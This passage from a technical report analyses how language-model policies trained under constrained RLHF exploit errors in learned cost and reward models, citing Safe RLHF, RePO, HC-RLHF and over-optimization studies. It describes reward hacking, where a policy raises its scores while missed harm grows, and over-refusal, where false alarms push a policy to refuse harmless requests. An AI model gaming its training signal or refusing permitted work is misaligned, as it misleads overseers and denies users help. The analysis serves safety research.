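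*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points to the same weakness in the KL penalty. The penalty on an answer depends on how much more often the policy writes it than the reference model does, so when the policy happens to write a rare bad answer, the penalty may be small or even negative.

Raising $\lambda$ hardly helps, because the cost model assigns the same cost to the harmful answers it misses as to safe, helpful ones. With $\lambda$ held at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.25, the missed harmful answers still make up 75% of all answers. The small drop from 86% occurs because refusals become more common relative to both kinds of answer.

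The table shows the result of training to the exact optimum, but real training stops well short of that. PPO moves in small steps, and Safe RLHF also keeps the policy imitating its fine-tuning examples. Training can also reward a missed harm only after the policy writes one, and a batch of 128 answers to requests like this one has a 12% chance of containing at least one. But each reward makes another missed harm more likely, so their frequency grows faster once it starts to rise.

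Repeated rounds increase the drift because each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. With $\beta$ at 1 and the same scores in every round, missed harm would rise from 1.3% after one round to 9.7% after two and 45% after three. But Safe RLHF retrains its cost model between rounds, and exploitation makes the error easier to find. Labeling a thousand responses to this kind of request would turn up about one missed harm before training and 13 after the first round. If the labelers recognize those 13 as harmful, the next cost model can learn from them.

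### Refusals and other text that scores low

The cost model's false alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a novelist asks how a character could get back into a locked house, and the reference model is equally likely to refuse (reward 0, cost −5) or give a safe, useful answer (reward 2). The table shows how often the best policy gives the useful answer at $\beta = 1$ when the cost model correctly scores that answer at −3 and when it wrongly scores it at +1.

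| Weight on cost (λ) | Useful answer scored −3 | Useful answer scored +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | under 0.01% |

The policy shifts toward refusals even without a false alarm, though a false alarm speeds up the shift. Both answers in the middle column are safe and have costs below zero. The refusal scores higher at high $\lambda$ only because its cost is lower.

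The adaptive multiplier therefore trades one kind of exploitation for the other. Training favors refusals while $\lambda$ is high, and whatever harm the cost model misses once $\lambda$ has fallen. Dai and colleagues found that policies trained with high fixed weights (5 and above) became safer but less helpful.

RePO penalizes only costs above zero, so it would leave the middle column at 88% for every $\lambda$. Its $\lambda$ never falls, so it offers less protection against false alarms. By its formula, the policy would give the answer scored +1 half the time when $\lambda$ is 2 and almost never when $\lambda$ is 15, the cap in the Alpaca experiment.

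Peng and colleagues warn that meaningless text may also get better scores from the reward and cost models. They say that carefully scaling the two scores helps prevent this, and they multiplied the reward part of the training signal by 0.1 or 0.05.

A sample output from RePO suggests a milder form of the problem. Asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF model declined in one sentence. RePO's model declined, explained why, suggested following the player on social media, advised the user to protect their own data, thanked them, and added a disclaimer about machine-generated text. The response is harmless, but most of it doesn't help the user. Training may have favored the extra text because cautious phrases lower the learned cost, though a single example isn't enough to establish this.

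In another test, both learned scores favored RePO's version of Llama3.2-3B over the Safe RLHF version, but GPT-4o preferred each model's answer 42 times on 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged 86% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 73% of Safe RLHF's, so it presumably found some of RePO's answers less helpful or less detailed. RePO won clearly on three of the four other prompt sets and more narrowly on the fourth, so the tie doesn't show a general pattern of excessive caution.

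Over-refusal has to be measured on requests that should be answered, because refusing a dangerous request is usually right. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking in a way that would suit cost models. A large judge model that plays no part in training labels a response as reward hacking if the response refuses when a reference answer doesn't, shrinks to a short stock refusal, or looks safe without doing the task. A second measure considers only responses that the training reward scores above the starting model's, which shows whether hacking earns a higher reward. The equivalent for Safe RLHF would count how many of the responses whose learned cost fell during training became needless refusals.

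Pandit and colleagues found false alarms in Safe RLHF's cost model, which give reason to expect some over-refusal. These errors push a policy away from good answers. How far they pushed the Beaver models depends on the size of $\lambda$ and on how often harmless requests set off a false alarm.

### What over-optimization curves predict

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

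The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

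Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. Because KL is the square of $d$, a policy has no net gain in gold score once its KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't change the curve of gold-standard reward against KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger proxy reward models and more data to train them raised the peak reward. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help.

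*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall even with direct methods like DPO, which drop the separate reward model. The constrained versions of DPO may therefore have the same problem.

The main condition for these curves is sustained optimization pressure. Safe RLHF applies it to the reward throughout training, but to the cost only while $\lambda$ is well above zero. The pressure on the cost should fade once the policy reaches the limit, but Beaver-v1 ended up more than 11 points below its limit, far enough that actual harm could have started to rise while the modeled cost kept falling.

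The gold score is also an average, so it can hide growth in rare harms, which harm limits are partly meant to prevent. Suppose training cuts the harm that the cost model recognizes from 50% of answers to 1%, while the harm it misses grows from 0.1% to 1.3%. A curve of total harm would show a steady improvement, from 50.1% to 2.3%, even though missed harm grew 13-fold.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is harder to apply to cost models. Safe RLHF's first round had about 31,000 pairs, well above the threshold, but BeaverTails-330k has only about 550 distinct pairs for child abuse. A cost model can use what it learns from one category in another, so a small category is easier to learn than a separate dataset of the same size. But Gao and colleagues' gold model labeled pairs consistently, while human labelers often disagree, so human-labeled data may require more comparisons.

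### When a KL penalty can't contain the error

Gao and colleagues also considered a simple explanation: the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. If the true score varies three times as much as the noise, the policy gets 0.75 points for every point it seems to gain. That is a disappointing rate, but true quality would never fall. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or the errors were related to quality.

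Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, some policies can reach any average score, however high, while staying as close to the reference model as we like. Such a policy almost always copies the reference model, but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error in its score.

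The table compares a heavy tail, where a score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, to a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$. In every case, moving a small share of the policy's answers above $t$ raises its average score by at least 10 points.

| Scores above | Share of answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

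With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the scores become more extreme, so no fixed KL penalty can prevent it. The required divergence never falls much below 10 with the light tail.

The low tail of a cost model's scores is the dangerous one because training pushes costs down. If the cost model gave some strange text a cost of −1,000, a policy could write that text 1% of the time and give answers with a cost of +10 the other 99%. The average cost would be −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. This is an extreme case of safety compensation, which RePO and CS-RLHF both rule out.

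Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and also searched for token sequences that scored as high as possible. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the reference model's average. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02 points. They didn't test cost models, and they note that a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

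If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty provably makes true quality rise without limit. A cost model fails at least two of these conditions. Safety has an upper bound, because an answer can't be safer than harmless. The model's errors also aren't independent of true quality, because a subtle harmful answer is both worse than a crude one and more likely to get a low cost.

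Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimization improves quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a score is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors occur only for mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors raise their scores, and strong optimization leaves average quality no better than at the start. This happens even though every score in the example lies between −5 and 4, because the errors are concentrated in mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think a link of this kind between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The spread of the harm that a cost model misses matters in the same way.

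### Keeping each score in its reliable range

If a learned score is reliable only up to a point, a developer can stop optimizing it there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) applies this idea to rewards made up of several parts. Like Safe RLHF, it uses Lagrange multipliers, but uses them to keep each reward model in the range where it is a useful guide to quality. It also introduces a way to search for the edge of that range during a single training run.

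*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains how to find the point past which raising the reward no longer helps, when there is only one learned reward model. The researchers trained policies to maximize the learned reward with no KL penalty, compared that reward with a gold model's score, and noted the reward at which the gold score stopped improving. They repeated this several times and kept the lowest value. The final policy stays as close as possible to the reference model while reaching that reward.

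Safe RLHF has an upper limit on cost but no floor. Developers could set a floor at the cost below which people no longer find the answers any safer. Training would not reward costs below the floor, which would remove the incentive to turn a good answer into a refusal. A ceiling on reward would limit missed harm. In the three-answer example, a ceiling of 1.8 on the average reward would keep missed harm at 1.3%, even if the developer had set a much smaller $\beta$.

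This works only if the gold model detects the harm that the cost model misses. Otherwise, the plot shows no turning point. The edge must also stay fixed, but a range found with one policy may be wrong for one that behaves differently. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's reliability depends partly on which answers the reward leads the policy to produce. A ceiling on average reward can also miss a few answers with very high rewards among many ordinary ones.

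### What RePO's two judges found

The RePO experiments come closest to directly comparing the training cost model with an outside judge. Peng and colleagues scored answers with the training cost model and also had GPT-4o rate answers for safety from 0 to 10, counting scores above 5 as safe. GPT-4o rated answers to 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and to four other prompt sets, on physical safety, hateful text, controversial topics and malicious instructions. The table gives the share of answers rated safe.

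| Starting model | Method | Cost model, PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4o, 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | GPT-4o, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 43.99% | 48% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 81% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | 80.72% | 69% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | 96.08% | 94% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 41.59% | 37% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 73% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | 53.73% | 35% | 24.95% |
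| | RePO | 91.46% | 86% | 68.60% |

The cost model rated 91% of Safe RLHF's Alpaca answers safe, while GPT-4o rated only 51% safe across all its prompts. Most of this gap comes from the difference in prompts, not from exploitation of the cost model. Alpaca-7B, which had not been optimized against the cost model, already shows a 20-point gap. When both judges rate answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the gap shrinks to about 10 points for Safe RLHF and 2 for RePO.

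The remaining 10 points might reflect exploitation of the cost model's errors, because on those prompts GPT-4o rated the untrained model slightly safer than the cost model did. But with 100 prompts, chance alone could move each of GPT-4o's figures by 5 to 10 points. The Llama3.2-3B results also suggest otherwise, since the gap for Safe RLHF is about 4 points both before and after training.

SACPO serves as a control because it learns directly from labeled answers without using the cost model's scores, so it can't exploit them during training. Yet its gaps on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts are 12 and 19 points, larger than Safe RLHF's. Gaps this large can evidently arise without exploitation, perhaps because the two judges differ on which answers count as unsafe.

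If training had greatly increased missed harm, GPT-4o would probably have rated the trained model less safe than its starting model on at least one set of prompts. It did not do so for Safe RLHF or RePO, with either starting model. The smallest improvement was on physical safety prompts, which invite dangerous everyday advice. For Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca, the share of safe answers to these prompts rose only from 16% to 22%. Training seems to have failed to address this harm rather than encouraged it.

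Peng and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from overfitting to the learned scores. The results support them on the overall direction, since both judges found large gains. But total harm could easily fall by a large amount even if the harm that the cost model misses rose slightly. Peng and colleagues also didn't run the cost model on the other four sets, because they doubted its accuracy there, so nobody can check which unsafe answers it would have passed.

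### What the fall in human-labeled harm rules out

The best evidence against large-scale exploitation comes from the Beaver experiments, in which human labelers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. At most 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses therefore contained harm that the labelers found and the cost models missed.

Whether missed harm grew or shrank depends on how much there was at the start. If a cost model missed 14% of Alpaca-7B's harmful answers, in line with the accuracy of the later rounds, missed harm started at about 7.4% of all answers and fell by at least two thirds. If it missed 4%, in line with the first round, missed harm started at about 2.3%, and the labels are compatible with no change. Dai and colleagues could narrow this down by reporting how many of the remaining harmful answers had costs below zero.

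If the cost model missed a high proportion of the harmful answers that remain after training, that would not prove exploitation. Training removes the harmful answers that the cost model detects, so the ones it misses make up more of the remainder even if they never become more common. Exploitation means that missed harm grows as a share of all answers.

For their plots of reward and cost, Dai and colleagues had each model pick the most likely word at every step. If the people who labeled harm saw the same answers, the 2.45% leaves out harmful answers that the policy gives only some of the time. In the three-answer example, always giving the most likely kind of answer would hide missed harm completely at both 1.3% and 9.7%, and the harm would appear only after it became the most common kind of answer.

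In Pandit and colleagues' expert check, two cost models each scored answers from both Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF. The results allow another test, which they don't discuss. If policies learn to exploit the cost model they train against, each cost model should do worse on answers from the policy trained against it. The table gives the share of answers passed as safe that experts then found harmful.

| Cost model | Safe RLHF's answers | CS-RLHF's answers |
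|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| CS-RLHF's | 9.2% | 6.2% |

Safe RLHF's answers did worse with both cost models, by about the same ratio. This suggests a general difference between the policies, with no sign of exploitation specific to one cost model. However, the top row is based on only 8 and 13 harmful answers, and two cost models with the same blind spots would also produce this pattern.

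### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to track harm with an independent measure during training under a cost limit. Chittepu and colleagues used an independent judge for RAD, but only after training. They state that the reward and cost plots in their earlier work on HC-RLHF came from the same learned models that guided training.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests an existing safety judge before using it as a reward, then tracks where the judge's remaining errors lie. It also cites a 2026 study by Wang in which language models were trained against a fixed judge of whether answers were correct. The extent to which the models exploited the judge correlated with its accuracy. If the same holds for harm, a cost model's accuracy on the current policy's answers would be the first thing to measure.

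A direct test could save the policy at regular intervals during an ordinary Safe RLHF run, along with $\lambda$, the KL divergence and the learned reward and cost scores. Each saved policy would answer the same prompts at the temperature used in deployment. People who had labeled none of the training data would judge a random sample of the answers that the cost model scored as safe. If the harmful share of these answers rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 1 harmful answer at the start and 13 at the end. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take more than 20,000 labels at each point.

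The prompts should include harmless requests with alarming words, so that the same run also measures over-refusal. If needless refusals increased while $\lambda$ was high and missed harm increased after $\lambda$ fell, that would be strong evidence for both kinds of exploitation.

The run would need a comparison, because the amount of missed harm might change for reasons other than exploitation. The researchers could split the labeled data in half, train a cost model on each half, and train a policy against each cost model. Each cost model would score both policies' answers. If a cost model missed more harm in answers from the policy trained against it than in answers from the other policy, and the difference grew during training, the first policy would be exploiting errors specific to that cost model. Only the human labels would reveal errors that both cost models share.

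A cheaper version could copy Gao and colleagues' design, with a strong safety judge in place of people. The judge would label the data for the cost model and then score every saved policy, which would make tens of thousands of labels affordable. This study could show how missed harm grows with the KL divergence, the size of the cost model and the number of harmful examples. It could not detect harm that the judge fails to recognize.

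## Safety margins, uncertainty estimates and independent tests

A policy can meet its cost limit and still do too much harm for three reasons. The developer may have measured its average cost on too few responses, the cost model may have scored harmful responses as safe, or users may send prompts that differ from those in the test. The table shows which of these errors each protection addresses.

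| Protection | Too few samples | Wrong cost model | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cost limit | yes, if the margin is wide enough | only if scores are slightly too low across the board | very little |
| HC-RLHF's confidence bound | yes | no | no |
| Several cost models | no | where the models disagree | where the models disagree |
| Human labels on fresh responses | yes, with enough labels | yes, except for harm that people miss | only if the test includes the new prompts |
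| Independent judge model | yes | yes, except for the judge's own errors | only if the test includes the new prompts |

### How HC-RLHF decides whether to release a model

Chittepu and colleagues designed HC-RLHF to deal with sampling error. The developer first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. The policy then trains for the highest reward that satisfies

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c] \le d$$

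where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c]$ is the average cost of the sampled responses, $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c]$ is their standard deviation and $K$ sets the size of the margin. Training aims below the limit on purpose, because a policy that has trained on a set of prompts can look safer on them than it really is.

After training, the policy answers the $m$ prompts in the safety set and the cost model scores the answers. The developer then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

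$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $m$ costs. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence in a large sample. If $U$ is at or below the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the starting model.

Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the safety set has 4,000 prompts. The bound is then 0.2 above the measured average, so with a limit of zero, a model passes if its measured average is −0.2 or lower. The margin during training is much wider:

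$$K = 4\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. With 128 responses in a batch, $K$ is about 0.5, so training aims for an average of about −5.

The standard deviation also changes how much individual responses count in training. In this example, a response 10 points above the average counts as 12.5 points above, and one 10 points below counts as only 7.5 below. This weakens safety compensation slightly, although the release test still uses only the average.

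The theorem guarantees that the procedure returns a model over the limit at most 10% of the time. It doesn't guarantee that 90% of the returned models meet the limit. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, the test would pass at most 10% of them, but every model it passed would be over the limit. Retrying also weakens the guarantee, because a developer who tests ten such models, each on fresh prompts, has up to a 65% chance that at least one passes.

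### What the experiments showed

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, each time on 1,000 resampled training prompts, with a cost limit of zero and 90% confidence. They then used the cost model to score each returned model on a large held-out set, and none exceeded the limit. At 95% confidence, 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, the rate the theorem allows.

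Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. The candidates probably passed mainly because of the wide training margin.

In a second experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B once with each method at each of five limits, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They again used the cost model to check whether the average met the limit.

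| Cost limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

With one run per limit, the table can't establish a failure rate for either method, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

They also had an outside model compare the two methods' answers. They call the judge GPT-4 in the main text but specify GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in the appendix. The table gives the share of comparisons that HC-RLHF won, tied and lost.

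| Comparison | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 83 prompts in eight harm categories | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |

HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness is too large to attribute to chance. Its lead in harmlessness is of borderline statistical significance for each model alone, though it leads on both. The helpfulness result is surprising because a stricter margin on cost should limit how far training can raise reward. HC-RLHF also replaced the PPO algorithm used in the original Safe RLHF with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may explain some of the gain.

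### Why more samples don't fix the cost model

Because the theorem defines harm as the average learned cost, each score counts in the proof as an unbiased measurement of harm, regardless of how people would judge the response.

If 1% of responses are harmful but have a learned cost of −3 instead of 10, correcting their scores would raise the average cost by 0.13. The table compares that error with the margin in the release test, again with a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence.

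| Responses in the safety test | Margin for sampling error | Error from missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

With 4,000 responses, the margin happens to be wide enough to cover the cost model's error. A larger test narrows the margin without reducing that error, so with a million responses, a language model with a learned average of −0.02 passes, although its correct average would be 0.11.

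The t-test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which doesn't need this assumption but requires known upper and lower limits on the costs. If all costs lie between −30 and 30, using it increases the margin for 4,000 responses from 0.2 to 1.0. The larger margin allows for unusual score distributions, but not for errors in the cost model that produces the scores.

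The theorem also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts could become more common after release and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A policy with an average cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and +10 on attacks stays well below a limit of zero when attacks make up 1% of prompts, but exceeds it when they make up more than a third.

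### A stricter limit as the simplest margin

A developer can get a safety margin without a new method by lowering the cost limit. Dai and colleagues did this when they lowered it from 0 to −3. In the five-limit experiment, Safe RLHF met a limit of −7, so a developer who needed an average cost of −4 could have set the limit at −7 and had a margin of 3.

HC-RLHF's training condition has much the same effect. With the numbers above, it is close to running Safe RLHF with the limit lowered by 5. Chittepu and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their results can't show that the standard-deviation term works better than a lower limit. The term does have the practical advantage of widening the margin automatically when costs vary more. The held-out test is useful regardless, and a developer could apply it to a policy trained by any method.

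A stricter limit corrects a uniform error, such as a cost model that scores every response 3 points too low. It helps much less when the cost model misses certain harms, because the policy can meet the stricter limit by refusing other prompts more often.

Some methods set the margin from labeled examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, describes a pessimistic threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful example in the dataset, but with 100 such examples, up to about 3% of new ones from the same source could score below the threshold, at 95% confidence. The threshold can also misclassify many safe answers. If the cost model gives a single known harmful answer a cost of −3, every safe answer with a cost above −3 counts as harmful.

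*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a machine's harm scores against human judgments so that the developer can control, with a stated level of confidence, how bad the worst outcomes are by human standards. The method accounts for sampling error and for disagreement between the machine and people, but only for responses like the ones people labeled.

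### Raising the cost where models disagree

Another approach is to train several cost models and be pessimistic where they disagree. The policy could train against the highest of their scores, or against

$$c_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = \bar c(x,y) + k\,s(x,y)$$

where $\bar c$ is now the models' average score for a response, $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores and $k$ sets the degree of pessimism. The table uses five cost models and $k = 1$.

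| Response | Five learned costs | Average | Pessimistic cost | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, recognized by one model | −3, −3, −2, −4, 6 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Harmful, missed by all | −3, −3, −2, −4, −3 | −3 | −2.4 | −2 |
| Safe but unusual | −2, 3, −4, 1, −3 | −1 | 1.6 | 3 |

Pessimism fixes the first row, barely changes the second and creates a false alarm in the third.

The models' scores are comparable only if they share a zero point, and rankings alone don't set one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this for reward models by pushing the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero. Cost models need safe-or-harmful labels instead, because their zero has to separate safe answers from harmful ones.

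### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Researchers first tested this kind of pessimism on reward models in 2023 and 2024. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a large "gold" model stands in for people, but trained five smaller reward models instead of one. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labelers. They then compared the average of the five scores with two pessimistic versions, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

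Choosing the best-scoring of up to 12,500 sampled answers did not lead to over-optimization with either pessimistic version of the combined score, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

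Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but scored the answers a policy produced after training differently. Scores varied more between models with different pretraining, and ensembles of these models worked better. On a summarization task, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

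But the ensemble's members also shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. The ensemble didn't prevent either change because all its members gave high scores to the lists and the longer summaries.

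Running several large models takes a lot of computation, so others have shared most of the weights among ensemble members and trained only small add-ons called LoRA adapters. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike to give useful uncertainty estimates, so they added a loss term that pushes the members apart. Penalizing disagreement then eliminated over-optimization in their summarization test. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that three members worked better than one, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from their average score worked no better than using the average alone.

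Results from 2026 support the more cautious view. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve grade-school math problems, using an ensemble of several language models to judge its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically that averaging tends to cancel errors on which the members differ, but leaves errors that all members share, which the trained model can still exploit.

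### Pessimistic harm costs

No published study appears to train a language model against an ensemble of harm-cost models. The closest recent work is on control tasks such as simulated robots and driving, where researchers know the true cost and can check the estimates against it.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) combines a pessimistic estimate of cost with careful exploration. The method was clearly safer on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, where costs were sparse, it only matched or slightly beat the best existing method. Its main stated limitation is the reliability of its uncertainty estimates. Both points are discouraging for language models, where serious harm is rare and a cost model has few examples from which to estimate its own uncertainty.

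*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that a cost estimate with an added uncertainty penalty stays above the true cost if the method's set of plausible models includes the true one. An ensemble of cost models could support a similar guarantee only if, for each kind of harm, at least one model detected it.

The gain from an ensemble depends on how much its members' errors overlap. Suppose each of five cost models misses 14% of harmful responses. If their errors were independent, all five would miss only about one harmful response in 19,000. If half of each model's misses were common to all of them, the ensemble would still miss at least 7%, however many similar models the developer added.

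The members of an ensemble are likely to share many errors, because they are usually trained on the same labels, including any mistakes the annotators had in common. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move the policy toward text unlike the training data, on which all the members make the same wrong prediction, so low disagreement doesn't mean that a response resembles that data.

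Taking the highest score from several cost models increases false alarms. If each of five models wrongly flags 14% of safe responses and their errors are independent, using the highest score wrongly flags 53%. Refusals are familiar text that every cost model scores low, so pessimistic scoring favors them over useful answers that look unusual. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative on good answers, and Coste and colleagues say the same of taking the worst score. Neither group measured refusals, so the size of this effect under a cost limit is unknown.

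### Human labels on fresh responses

The most direct check on the cost model is to have people label new responses from the finished policy. If they find no harm in $n$ randomly chosen responses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of $3/n$ on the harm rate at 95% confidence. It follows from asking how high the rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of finding nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

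About 3,000 labeled responses with no harm therefore support a rate below 0.1%. Finding even one harmful response raises the number of labels required.

| Harmful responses found | Labels for a rate below 0.1% | Labels for a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Test labels must be much more accurate than the labels that train a cost model. If one safe-or-harmful label in ten is wrong, as the agreement rate in BeaverTails-330k implies, annotators would mark about 300 of 3,000 safe responses as harmful. A majority vote of three would still leave about 84 false alarms, so experts would have to review the flagged responses. If reviewers miss 20% of harmful responses, 3,000 responses all labeled safe support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.125%, rather than below 0.1%. The labels provide no evidence about how often a kind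 of harm occurs if no reviewer recognizes it.

The result also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 prompts are dangerous and the policy handles all 30 safely. That is still compatible with a harm rate of almost 10% on dangerous prompts. If half of the prompts users later send are dangerous, the overall harm rate could approach 5%, about 50 times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

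A developer can reduce this risk by testing dangerous prompts separately and repeating the test as usage changes. Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on the HarmBench attacks, which they had not used to train the policies or choose among them. This tests responses to unfamiliar prompts better than held-out questions from the training dataset would, though users can still invent attacks that HarmBench doesn't contain.

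### Judge models and their errors

Because human labels are expensive, researchers often have a language model judge the responses instead. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use a flawed judge without taking its verdicts at face value. People label a small set of responses, which shows how often the judge catches harm (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags safe responses (its false positive rate, FPR). If the true harm rate is $h$, the judge will flag a share

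$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,h$$

of all responses. The developer can therefore convert a limit on true harm into a limit on flagged responses. Feng and colleagues then lower that limit to allow for sampling error in both the judge's verdicts and the estimates of its error rates.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of a policy's responses are harmful. If exactly 1% were harmful, the judge would flag 5.85% of responses. With 10,000 judged responses, and human labels on 100 harmful and 1,000 safe ones, the policy passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.7%, after allowing for error. Even a perfectly harmless policy would usually fail, because the judge would flag 5% of its responses. By the rule of three, it would have been enough for humans to label 300 responses and find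 none harmful.

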